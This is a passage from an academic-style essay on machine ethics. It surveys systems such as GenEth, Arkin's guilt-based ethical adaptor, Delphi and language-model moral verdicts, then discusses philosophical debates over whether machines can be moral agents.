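One of the Andersons' examples is a car that can take over from its driver. In the first case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the ethicist says the car should not interfere. In the second, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says the car should take control. For each case, the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's:

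| Case | Better action | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Driver drifts | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The program also reverses each row to get an example of a wrong answer. It begins with a principle that accepts everything and raises the minimum differences until the principle rejects the wrong answers. For the first case alone, the principle need only require that the better action score no more than one point lower on autonomy.

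The second case breaks that principle, because the right action now scores two points lower on autonomy. The program therefore replaces it with a principle that has two clauses. One action is preferable to another if:

- it scores at least one point higher on staying in lane; or
- it scores no more than one point lower on staying in lane, and no more than one point lower on autonomy.

This gives the ethicist's answer in both cases. If the ethicist later enters two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must withdraw a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. This may be the most useful thing the program does, since people are often sure that two cases differ before they can say how.

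The principle derived from six driving cases has five clauses. One makes an action preferable if it is better at staying in lane, whatever its other scores, and another does the same for preventing imminent harm to people. If the car can avoid a child only by leaving its lane, staying in lane satisfies the first clause and swerving satisfies the second, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driver might meet. One more case would resolve this conflict, but somebody would have to notice it first.

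Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, search and rescue, reminders to take medicine, and patients who refuse treatment. The ethicists chose the program's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. The result is less impressive because 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. The most disputed questions were about whether to keep trying to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists really disagree.

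GenEth can also explain its answers. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), it can report how two options compared on each feature and cite the principle that decided between them. It can even trace a clause of the principle back to the case that produced it. This is much closer to a moral reason than the Hokkaido program's list of emotion words. But if a user asks why staying in lane should outweigh the driver's autonomy, the program can only point to an ethicist who thought so, because its output is an inference about what follows from the ethicists' verdicts.

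### SIROCCO and Guarini's network

Lawyers and doctors often reason from one case to another without first agreeing on a principle. Philosophers call this casuistry, and Anderson and Anderson place two other systems in that tradition.

Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO stores past cases in professional engineering ethics, along with the principles that applied to them. When a user describes a new problem, it predicts which of these cases and principles are relevant. An engineer who has promised a client confidentiality and then finds a dangerous fault in the client's building might get back earlier cases about secrecy and public safety. SIROCCO doesn't judge what the engineer should do, so an engineer who disagrees with the old decisions can still use it.

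Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, built a system that does give verdicts. He trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing or allowing someone to die as acceptable or unacceptable. The cases had different motives and consequences. A neural network is a program that adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its outputs match a set of examples, so it might learn to treat killing in self-defence differently from killing for money without being given a rule about self-defence.

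The network separates the cases by placing those it treats alike close together in what amounts to an internal map. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, interprets this map as having a structure of implicit reasons. But he says that the network on its own cannot explicitly represent reasons or offer them to itself or anyone else. Another process would have to use the map to do that, perhaps by finding the nearest earlier case and arguing from the resemblance.

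Guarini's networks also bear on a dispute about whether moral judgement needs principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of the view that it does not, suggested that neural networks might help to explain how people classify cases without principles. A network does reach verdicts without using explicit principles, but Guarini doubts that this helps Dancy. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he argues that when we compare cases we rely on many dimensions of similarity, which we can try to capture in short standards such as "causing a death counts against an act". A network can follow a pattern of that kind without containing any sentence that describes it, just as a child can learn to take turns without being able to say why.

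### A robot with a number called guilt

These three systems do not use emotion, and the Hokkaido program uses it as evidence about other people. Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology instead gave a simulated military robot a stand-in for an emotion of its own. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presented the first prototype, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) explains it in detail.

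The adaptor works alongside an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed strike against the laws of war before the robot fires. In one simulation, the governor stops an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counts as a protected cultural site. The adaptor deals with strikes that pass this check but still go wrong. After each strike, the robot compares the actual damage with its forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, a number called guilt rises. Criticism from a human operator can also raise it.

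The amount comes from a formula that Arkin and colleagues adapted from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

Guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is how guilt-inducing the situation is, *θ* is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the mission gets more important. To find *β*, the adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results, and includes any contribution from the operator.

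In the researchers' example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit, having predicted no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two of them and badly damages a building. Each civilian death has a weight of 1. Civilian deaths beyond what the mission allows have a weight of 50, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25, in both cases multiplied by how far the forecast was out, which here is one step. For a mission of medium importance *a* is 0.75, and the example leaves out the threshold and the operator's contribution:

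0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest limits. The helicopter has now passed the limit for bombs and can no longer use them. It attacks a second target with missiles and kills more civilians, which raises its guilt to the maximum of 100 and disables every weapon. It can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, so the weapons stay off until people review what happened or an operator overrides the adaptor.

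The two deaths themselves account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Nearly all the rest comes from the robot's failure to predict the damage. If the mission had allowed for two civilian deaths and the robot had forecast them, they would have added almost nothing, although people often feel worse about a death they foresaw. The same strike would produce 77 points in an unimportant mission and 38.5 in a very important one. Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary placeholders for a demonstration, but any choice of weights will contain moral judgements of this kind, made by the designers or commanders.

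The researchers do not claim that the robot feels guilty. They say in a footnote that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable that can change the robot's behaviour. In the psychological model they started from, guilt also involves judging oneself responsible, thinking badly of oneself, worrying about the act and wanting to make amends. The adaptor keeps little more than the effect on later conduct. People don't attribute guilt to a fuse, which also cuts the power after something goes wrong. Still, a weapon that shuts down after unexpected civilian deaths is probably safer than one that doesn't, whether or not "guilt" is a good name for the mechanism.

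A person who feels guilty may come to see that a rule they had followed was a bad one. Arkin and colleagues planned a similar feature, a post-mission review that could add prohibitions to the robot's list, but they had not built it. As built, the robot becomes more restricted as its guilt rises, but its standard for what counts as a wrong stays the same.

### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a system that gave a moral verdict on almost any act a visitor typed in. Like the Hokkaido program, Delphi depends on what many people think, but it uses explicit moral judgements instead of inferring people's views from the emotions they express.

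*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the latest published account. The researchers combined 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from four existing datasets into a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. The people who made the judgements were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, who are paid to do small online tasks. The researchers then used the collection to train a language model that had already been trained on common-sense questions. The model needed this earlier training because many moral questions depend on how the world works. For example, judging whether you may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowledge of electric shocks.

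Delphi's answers are short phrases such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", and they can change sensibly with the details. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On examples it had not seen, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 60.2% for the older GPT-3.

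Jiang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose training does not fully equip a language model to predict people's moral judgements. But the comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on more than a million judgements in the same format, while GPT-4 was given no examples. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included 30 examples, so some of the gap must come from exposure to how these particular crowdworkers label things.

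Delphi's mistakes soon became better known than its successes. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and some in favour of genocide. Within days the website carried a disclaimer. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the early Delphi also had difficulty with illegal acts that circumstances might excuse. An emergency may excuse running a red light, for example, but being in a hurry does not.

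To measure one kind of bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% of those about social and economic status, which included statements about poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so Delphi had apparently learned something about the difference between descriptive and normative claims. Its knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It correctly judged that kissing someone on the cheek in greeting is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

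Jiang and colleagues had expected some of this. They base Delphi on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls that one could discover the principles behind people's moral judgements by collecting many judgements and looking for patterns. Rawls later decided that principles of justice must also be able to correct common opinion, but Delphi works only from collected judgements.

The researchers therefore tried two ways of adding top-down guidance. For Delphi+, they gathered extra judgements on topics where users had exposed mistakes, which cut the error rate on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second system is a hybrid that combines Delphi with explicit rules. It splits "shooting a bear to save your child" into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and gets Delphi's verdict on each part and on paraphrases of the whole. It then adds verdicts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten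 moral rules, such as "do not kill". Because some of these verdicts will contradict others, the program searches for the combination that breaks the fewest logical constraints and bases its answer on it.

Readers can inspect the hybrid's rules and conflicts because they are written in plain words. But the researchers chose Gert's rules, and the program cannot decide that one of them is mistaken. When the original Delphi answers "It's wrong", it is predicting what its American crowdworkers would say, according to its developers, who add that they do not necessarily endorse those judgements.

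### How language models come to give moral verdicts

Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about moral questions. Nobody built these systems mainly to do ethics, and their verdicts come from a mixture of sources.

The first source is text. A language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, which includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns and a lot of abusive writing. This teaches it what people say about theft, for example, and how they argue about it, but at this stage it will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a reply to one.

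Human feedback narrows this range. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers train a second model to predict these choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. People may favour an answer partly because it is correct and partly because it sounds kind or cautious, but the recorded choice does not include the reason.

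Developers also write principles for a chatbot, which might include not helping anyone deceive a vulnerable person. A model then uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, or to rank them, and the developers use the results for further training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its version of this method "constitutional AI".

When a chatbot says that stealing money is wrong, it is usually impossible to tell which of these sources the answer came from. Unlike Delphi, the chatbot can also give reasons, often good ones, and apply them to a new case. But it produces both the verdict and the reasons by predicting words, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the model reached its verdict by that reasoning.

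*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned from moral arguments that they rewarded themselves for making. A language model extracted 185 candidate dilemmas from four classic books, and a logic program checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The 156 dilemmas that passed became 780 exercises, each approaching a dilemma from one of five ethical theories. The exercises had no verified moral answer, because the logic program could confirm that two duties conflict but not which should give way. The training made models "decisive but pliable", in the words of the paper's subtitle.

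### A test in Japanese

Rzepka, one of the creators of the emotion-searching program, has since helped to test language models on Japanese morality. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) presents a set of 77,896 short examples modelled on ETHICS, an American dataset. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled the examples, and three or four others checked each label by majority vote. The researchers left out examples that split the checkers evenly.

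Some examples test common sense, such as whether it is acceptable to throw a stone into a shrine's donation box. Others draw on moral and political theory. A model may have to determine which of two situations makes people happier, whether a duty belongs to a role, whether an excuse is good enough, or which character trait an action shows.

Takeshita and Rzepka gave each model 1,000 examples from each category, with eight solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.713 and the best Japanese model 0.497. GPT-4o was right on 94% of the common-sense examples but scored only 0.445 on character traits. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which gave credit for character traits only when a model judged a whole group of related examples correctly. Random guessing would score 0.031 there, which corresponds to groups of five yes-or-no questions. If mistakes were independent, a model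 that answered 85% of the individual questions correctly would score about 0.44. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

Some of GPT-4o's errors involved local customs. Japanese crowdworkers thought it unacceptable for one person to sing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, but GPT-4o did not. Other errors had nothing to do with Japan, such as judging it unacceptable to go shopping in midsummer *without* leaving a child in the car, or to recommend sweet-and-sour pork to a colleague with a shrimp allergy. GPT-4o may have reacted to "child", "car" and "midsummer" much as the Hokkaido program reacted to "misery" in a sentence about preventing war. GPT-4o makes such errors much less often, but they suggest that even a far more capable system can sometimes respond to alarming words rather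 than to the meaning of a sentence.

Local data can partly make up for a model's small size. *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement* (2024) enlarged an earlier Japanese dataset by replacing words in its sentences. In one sentence, somebody gives a 19-year-old something, and the right verdict depends on whether the word filled in is "alcohol", because Japanese law forbids drinking under 20. Training on the larger dataset raised a small language model's F-score on specifically Japanese sentences by 7.5 points, bringing it close to that of the much larger GPT-4 Turbo.

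Takeshita and Rzepka warn that a high score would not show that a model understands Japanese morality or that its verdicts are right, since each label depends on only a few people. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) uses experts instead. It gives language models 51 dilemmas from scientific research, on subjects such as authorship and animal use, each with an expert's opinion. Unlike a label of "acceptable", an expert's opinion can include a way to resolve the dilemma.

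### The systems compared

All these systems can change their answers if people give them new data, and some can change them without any help. The Hokkaido program's verdict on an act will change if bloggers start to write about that act differently. Examining the standard behind the answers and rejecting it is a separate ability. A chatbot comes closest to having it, because it can argue against a principle and change its verdict during a conversation, but its training stays the same until its developers alter it. The last column of the table concerns the standard, not the individual answers.

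| System | Source of values | Role of emotion | Does it represent reasons? | Can it revise its standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido program | Words for emotions and social consequences on the web | Evidence of public opinion | No, only the words it matched | No |
| GenEth | Ethicists' verdicts on cases | None | Yes, as duties and the clauses of a principle | Only when an ethicist adds or changes cases |
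| SIROCCO | Past cases and principles in engineering ethics | None | Yes, but it leaves the weighing to the user | No |
| Guarini's network | Cases with labels | None | Implicitly at most | Only through retraining |
| Ethical adaptor | Laws of war, designers' weights, operators' criticism | A "guilt" number that restricts weapons | It has rules and categories of harm, but nothing about why they matter | No; a review that could add rules remained a plan |
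| Delphi | Judgements by American crowdworkers | No separate role | No, though the hybrid version adds explicit rules | Only through retraining |
| Language models | Text, human feedback and written principles | No separate role by design; they learn from emotional writing | They can state reasons, which may not be what produced the verdict | They can criticise it in conversation, but lasting change requires new training |

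## The view that moral conduct needs no mind behind it

Imagine watching two carers on a hospital's security cameras. Both check on their patients, change the treatment as new information comes in, and learn from what worked before. One kills a patient and the other cures one. One carer is a person and the other is a machine, but you can't tell which from the footage.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders use an example like this to argue that both carers are moral agents. They call their position "mind-less morality". They count any agent that can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent, whether or not it has free will, feelings or any other mental states. Beings that act for moral reasons and bear responsibility are then only one kind of moral agent.

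One argument for this view is that a patient's survival matters just as much if the carer has no thoughts at all. Another is that we can observe what others do but have no direct access to their minds. We also already evaluate some conduct without holding anyone responsible for it. Parents correct a toddler who hits other children, even though the toddler is too young to blame, and a search-and-rescue dog does good by saving lives, even though it treats the search as a game. Floridi and Sanders add that philosophers have spent decades extending the class of moral patients to animals and ecosystems but have hardly asked whether to extend the class of moral agents too.

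### What makes something an agent

An earthquake also has terrible effects, so Floridi and Sanders need criteria that distinguish agents from mere causes. They propose three:

- Interactivity. The system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy. The system can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability. The system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

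Whether a system meets them depends on the "level of abstraction", the choice of what to observe. A collector may look at an old car's previous owners, a mechanic at its engine and an insurer at its market value. All three describe the same car, but none could answer the others' questions from their own observations.

Their best illustration is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes one bead for each move it made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them. The beads for bad moves gradually run out, and eventually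 Menace stops losing.

Someone who watches a single game sees Menace interact and make its own choices, but not learn. Someone who watches a tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads will notice that Menace always follows the same rule, drawing at random from the box, and that only the contents of the box change. At this third level it is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

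Floridi and Sanders accept this result. They deny that it makes agency a matter of taste, since some levels suit a purpose better than others, and they recommend the tournament level for most modern software because users cannot read the code. Oddly, this means a company could turn its product into a moral agent by keeping the code secret, and turn it back by publishing it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* raises a related objection by comparing the user's view with the designer's. It argues that if a fixed table controls a system, anyone with the designer's view can tell it from a human being, so the system is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

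The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, reports pilot results in which people who could see more of a robot's workings understood it better and thought it less autonomous. This is what Floridi and Sanders would expect, and it suggests that some of the autonomy we attribute to machines comes from not knowing how they work.

### Do the criteria admit too much?

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, the philosopher Giacomo Figà-Talamanca tests the criteria on the arm of an octopus. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When the animal brings food to its mouth, the arm itself controls where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. An arm also senses and handles objects, moves without detailed instructions from the brain, and stores movement patterns it has probably learned through practice. So it seems to be interactive,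 autonomous and adaptable.

Few people would call an octopus's arm an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing. Figà-Talamanca thinks the same is true of a self-driving car that changes its route around an obstacle. The car meets the criteria, but the journey belongs to the people who use and run the car. He would rather call such systems "scaffolds", unusually responsive parts of the environment that people use to act.

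Floridi and Sanders could accept an octopus's arm as an agent at a suitable level of abstraction, as they already accept companies. But the arm of a large octopus could drown a diver, which would make it a *moral* agent as well, and the term would then lack most of what people usually want from it. Part of the trouble is that AI researchers and philosophers use the same word differently. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or full moral responsibility, which philosophers usually expect. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature gives ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents without asking whether they can act at all.

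"Autonomy" causes a similar problem. Floridi and Sanders officially define it as changing state without a stimulus, which a battery clock does every second. In the hospital example, however, they describe the carers as governing themselves and making flexible decisions. They then say that such systems are free enough for their purposes because they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But the clock meets the official definition without choosing anything, so meeting it does not show that a system can choose.

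*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes the engineering sense of autonomy from the moral sense, as the opening section did. Véliz uses this distinction to object that causing effects unaided is not moral autonomy. Floridi and Sanders can avoid the objection by using only the engineering sense, but then they should stop talking of self-government and choice.

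Formosa and colleagues use the three criteria as an account of basic agency only, and they doubt that present AI systems have even that. A bacterium swims towards food to survive, whereas language models pursue objectives that others set and do not learn as they go. Whether an AI system learns, however, can depend on whether one considers the language model alone or the whole system. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes Voyager, a system that uses a language model to play the game Minecraft. It writes small programs for itself, stores the ones it needs and reuses them later. The whole system therefore changes its behaviour through experience, even if the language model inside it stays the same. The same question arises with Menace, whose rule is fixed but whose beads change.

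### Thresholds, and accountability without blame

Once a system counts as a moral agent, Floridi and Sanders judge it by a threshold. Some measure of its conduct must stay within a tolerance that people set using their own ethical judgement. An email filter, for example, does wrong when it deletes a message the user wanted or lets junk through, but it might count as morally good if it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages.

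The Hokkaido program's test results can illustrate this. Suppose the measure is the share of explicit errors and the tolerance is 5%. In the 2015 test, the older version fails with 8.8% and the newer version passes with 2.9%. But a program that answered "ambiguous" to everything, including murder, would make no explicit errors and would score best of the three. A better measure would exclude it. The moral judgement is made in choosing the measure and the tolerance, and the system has no part in that choice.

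Passing or failing the threshold does not make a system praiseworthy or blameworthy. Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to scold an app. The app can still be accountable without being responsible, in the sense explained in the opening section. Their human example is Oedipus, who tried hard not to kill his father but did. He was the source of the evil, but they think he was not responsible for it.

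Floridi and Sanders have a practical reason for wanting this category. Large teams write modern software, partly from components made by others, and other programs generate some of the code. When the software does harm, there may be no individual who is clearly at fault. Their earlier paper *Artificial Evil* suggested that such harm fits neither of the traditional classes, moral evils such as torture and natural evils such as earthquakes. If the program itself can be accountable, investigators need not keep looking for a guilty person who may not exist.

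Floridi and Sanders suggest three penalties for an accountable program, modelled on the censure of human wrongdoers: monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. These resemble what a mechanic does with faulty brakes. Floridi and Sanders also say that re-engineering a program no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river. It is therefore hard to see what calling a program accountable adds to saying that it caused harm and needs repair. Human accountability usually involves more, because we expect the person to answer for the act, perhaps by explaining or apologising for it.

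The best reply is probably that adaptable systems need a different kind of repair. Engineers can test a brake before anyone buys it, but a filter that keeps learning may go wrong months after its release, so somebody has to keep watching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises the related question of how long developers remain accountable for what their products do. This is a good reason to treat adaptable systems as a special class, but a weak reason to call them moral agents. Brey's term "moral factor" implies less. It applies to anything in a network of people and things that has moral implications, including an email filter.

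The choice of word also affects who is held responsible for mistakes. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift blame from the developers to opaque software. Floridi and Sanders do not intend that result, and their account allows both a developer and a program to be accountable, but a company's lawyers might still use the category to deflect blame from the company.

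Floridi has kept the central idea. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* announces a lecture in which he treats AI as a new kind of agency that can act effectively "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

### Is the emotion-searching program an agent?

The answer depends on how much of the program's surroundings we observe. A user of the version that searched the live web sees only phrases and verdicts, while an engineer also sees the search results, the word lists and the rule.

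| Criterion | What the user sees | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Passes: it takes a phrase and returns a verdict | Passes: it also sends queries and receives extracts |
| Autonomy | Seems to pass: a verdict can change although the user has done nothing | Fails: a new verdict is a response to new text on the web |
| Adaptability | Fails: questions and corrections from the user don't affect later verdicts | Fails: the word lists and the rule stay the same |

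The program is therefore not an agent at either level. The version that searched a stored collection of blogs does not even appear autonomous, since it should give the same answer every time.

If we observe the program and its developers together, they form an agent by all three criteria, because the laboratory as a whole interacts, takes initiatives and learns. Rzepka and Araki looked at the program's mistakes, shortened its emotion list and changed how it matched sentences. It seems right to attribute this learning to the laboratory rather than to the program alone.

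But the program would need only small changes to pass on its own. A programmer could let it run searches overnight and remove a word from its list whenever users rejected several verdicts based on that word. It would then be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. If it were put inside a toy that advises children, it could do good or harm, and Floridi and Sanders would have to call it a moral agent. Yet it would be no better at distinguishing a sentence about the misery of war from one about the misery of preventing a war. This is a stronger objection than the one about the octopus for anyone who wants to know whether the program makes moral judgements.

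### Learning morality from what people do

Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, propose a more ambitious system, which they call an artificial autonomous moral agent. It would learn from data on how people behave, sort that behaviour into moral patterns, and develop lasting dispositions of its own. They follow Guarini in not wanting to give the system rules. His neural network learned to classify killings from examples, but they care more about the agent's character than about classifying single acts. They describe the result as a form of virtue ethics for machines, an ethics that asks what sort of agent to be before asking which acts are right.

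Their method combines neural networks with evolutionary computation. Evolutionary methods start with many slightly different candidates and score each of them on a task. The best survive and produce altered copies, and the process repeats for many generations. Howard and Muntean consider an extension called NEAT, in which evolution can change a network's structure as well as the strength of its connections. Their example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, which has too little room for all the swimmers who want to climb in.

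They call the underlying theory "moral dispositional functionalism". Functionalists define a mental state, such as a belief, by its role in producing other states and behaviour, rather than by what it is made of, so a machine with the right stable dispositions could have moral cognition. On this view, an honest person is someone who reliably tells the truth even when it is against their interests, returns lost property and so on. If a machine has all these dispositions, it is unclear why being made of silicon should count against it.

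This is a much better candidate for moral agency than a verdict program, because it would have something like a character. But like the Hokkaido program, it is limited by its data. If most people in the data push swimmers away from the boat, the machine will learn to push too. It can do better only if the scoring rewards networks that depart from the majority, and then the designers must decide which departures are improvements. Howard and Muntean say their model reaches "a certain level of autonomy". A network can surprise its designers, but a surprising result may be a mistake, and it counts in the network's favour only if the network can tell whether it is one.

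Swoboda and Lauwaert apply functionalism to values instead of character. They say that a value ranks possible states of affairs and motivates people to bring about the better ones. An honest customer who cannot afford a book will rank leaving the shop without it above stealing it, even when no one is looking. A program that chooses among actions also ranks states of affairs, unlike a bridge. They report that agents in text-based games behaved more ethically when they had an "artificial conscience", a component that represents moral values, or received ethical instructions in their prompts. So a machine can have values in the sense of stable rankings that guide its actions. It is harder to say whether these are the machine's own values in any stronger sense, since somebody else supplied them.

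### Functional morality by degrees

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write about the design of moral machines, grade systems on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has a little ethical sensitivity and no autonomy, while an autopilot has a lot of autonomy and hardly any ethical sensitivity. The safety lock has only "operational morality", because its designers did all the moral thinking. A machine has "functional morality" once it can assess moral challenges and respond to them itself.

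MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for medical dilemmas, is an example of functional morality. It has considerable ethical sensitivity but responds only when a user consults it. The Hokkaido program is similar, although one could dispute how sensitive it is to ethics as opposed to emotional vocabulary. Neither program acts on the cases it assesses, so functional morality may not require agency.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn adds that an agent must act for reasons. On a common account that goes back to David Hume, a reason combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", such as a desire. For example, someone donates to a charity because they want to reduce suffering and believe the money will help. Misselhorn thinks a machine can have states that function like beliefs and desires without any feeling. She mentions attempts to give a robot vacuum cleaner an ethics module that takes animals' lives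 into account. Such a robot might have a quasi-belief that there is a ladybird in front of it and a quasi-desire not to kill animals, which together make it steer around the insect.

Misselhorn wants a moral agent's beliefs and pro-attitudes, such as desires, to be real parts of the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps us to predict it, and by that standard a chess computer wants to win. Misselhorn thinks this standard makes moral agency too easy to attain because it ignores what happens inside the machine. Her account is harder to satisfy than Floridi and Sanders's criteria. The Hokkaido program has something like a belief, that people associate theft with anger, but no attitude in favour of honesty or against theft. It would print "good" for theft if the counts were different. If a robot used the program's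 verdicts to decide what to do, the combined system would come closer to meeting her requirements.

Misselhorn does not think functional moral agents are full moral agents. Their competence is narrow, they have only some of the functions that make up human morality, and they bear no moral responsibility because they lack free will and intentionality of their own. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* makes the idea of degrees of agency more precise by rating each system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A trading program could score high on impact and low on acting for reasons. These profiles describe machines better than a yes-or-no answer, but they don't settle how high a system would have to score on each dimension before blaming it made sense.

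### Judging by appearances

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh asks whether we hold machines to a standard that people could not meet either. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), he shifts attention from what artificial agents are to how they appear to us and what they do. He later argued that if morality depends on emotions, today's robots cannot be fully moral, since they lack feelings and consciousness. But we never observe another person's feelings directly. We treat a friend as a moral agent because we see their tears and hear the tone of their apology. He thinks that if appearances are enough for people, a robot that learned to produce the right ones could enter our moral life as a "quasi-moral" agent.

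He is right that demanding proof of consciousness from robots alone would be unfair. The moral Turing test, which asks whether a judge can tell a machine's moral answers from a person's, appeals to the same sense of fairness. But we don't use appearances only as he suggests. Suppose a colleague comforts you after a death in the family, and you later find a message in which he calls it good practice for a part in a play. You would think differently of him, even though what he did hasn't changed. This makes sense only if his manner was misleading evidence of something else, such as concern for you.

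We also have reason to trust signs of regret in other people, because they have bodies and brains like ours and grew up in similar ways. A chatbot that has learned from millions of human apologies could produce a moving one for reasons other than regret, so its words are weaker evidence of regret. They are still some evidence, and they might become stronger evidence if we knew more about what produced them.

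### Storms and sums

The opening section left open whether ethics is more like a storm, which a computer can only imitate, or like arithmetic, which it can really do. Anything that reliably gets from certain numbers to the right total is adding, so a computer can add. A weather program doesn't produce a storm because it contains no wind or water. Some parts of ethical conduct resemble arithmetic, and others resemble a storm.

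A machine's moral conduct can have real effects when the machine acts outside a game. When Swoboda and Lauwaert's game agents refrain from stealing, no real person is spared a loss, because the owners are fictional. Swoboda and Lauwaert also discuss "spoofing", in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead the market. A program that refrains from spoofing on a real exchange does spare other traders a loss. Similarly, if a robot pulls a child out of a canal, the child is safe even if the robot has no inner life.

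Moral *inference* is more like arithmetic. GenEth really does derive a principle from its cases, and the Hokkaido program does infer something about public opinion. If moral questions have correct answers that follow from facts and principles, a machine could reach those too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because we can check a sum by a method everyone accepts, and we have no such method for deciding whether to lie to a dying patient.

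Some ethical acts, such as apologizing, promising, forgiving and expressing gratitude, depend on the person who performs them. An apology expresses regret, and a promise commits someone to doing something later. A machine can print "I'm sorry" and cause real relief, but if there is no regret behind the words, they only simulate an apology, as a weather program simulates a storm.

Credit for a good act raises the same difficulty. Kant's shopkeeper gives every customer the correct change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His motive does the customers no harm, but he deserves less credit than someone who would be honest at a loss. A swimmer who drowns while trying to save a child deserves a great deal of credit, though he did the child no good. So we cannot judge how much credit someone deserves from the result alone. Mind-less morality gives a good account of results, and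 its defenders are right that for many purposes results are what we should care about. For example, a hospital choosing between two machines should choose the one that harms fewer patients.

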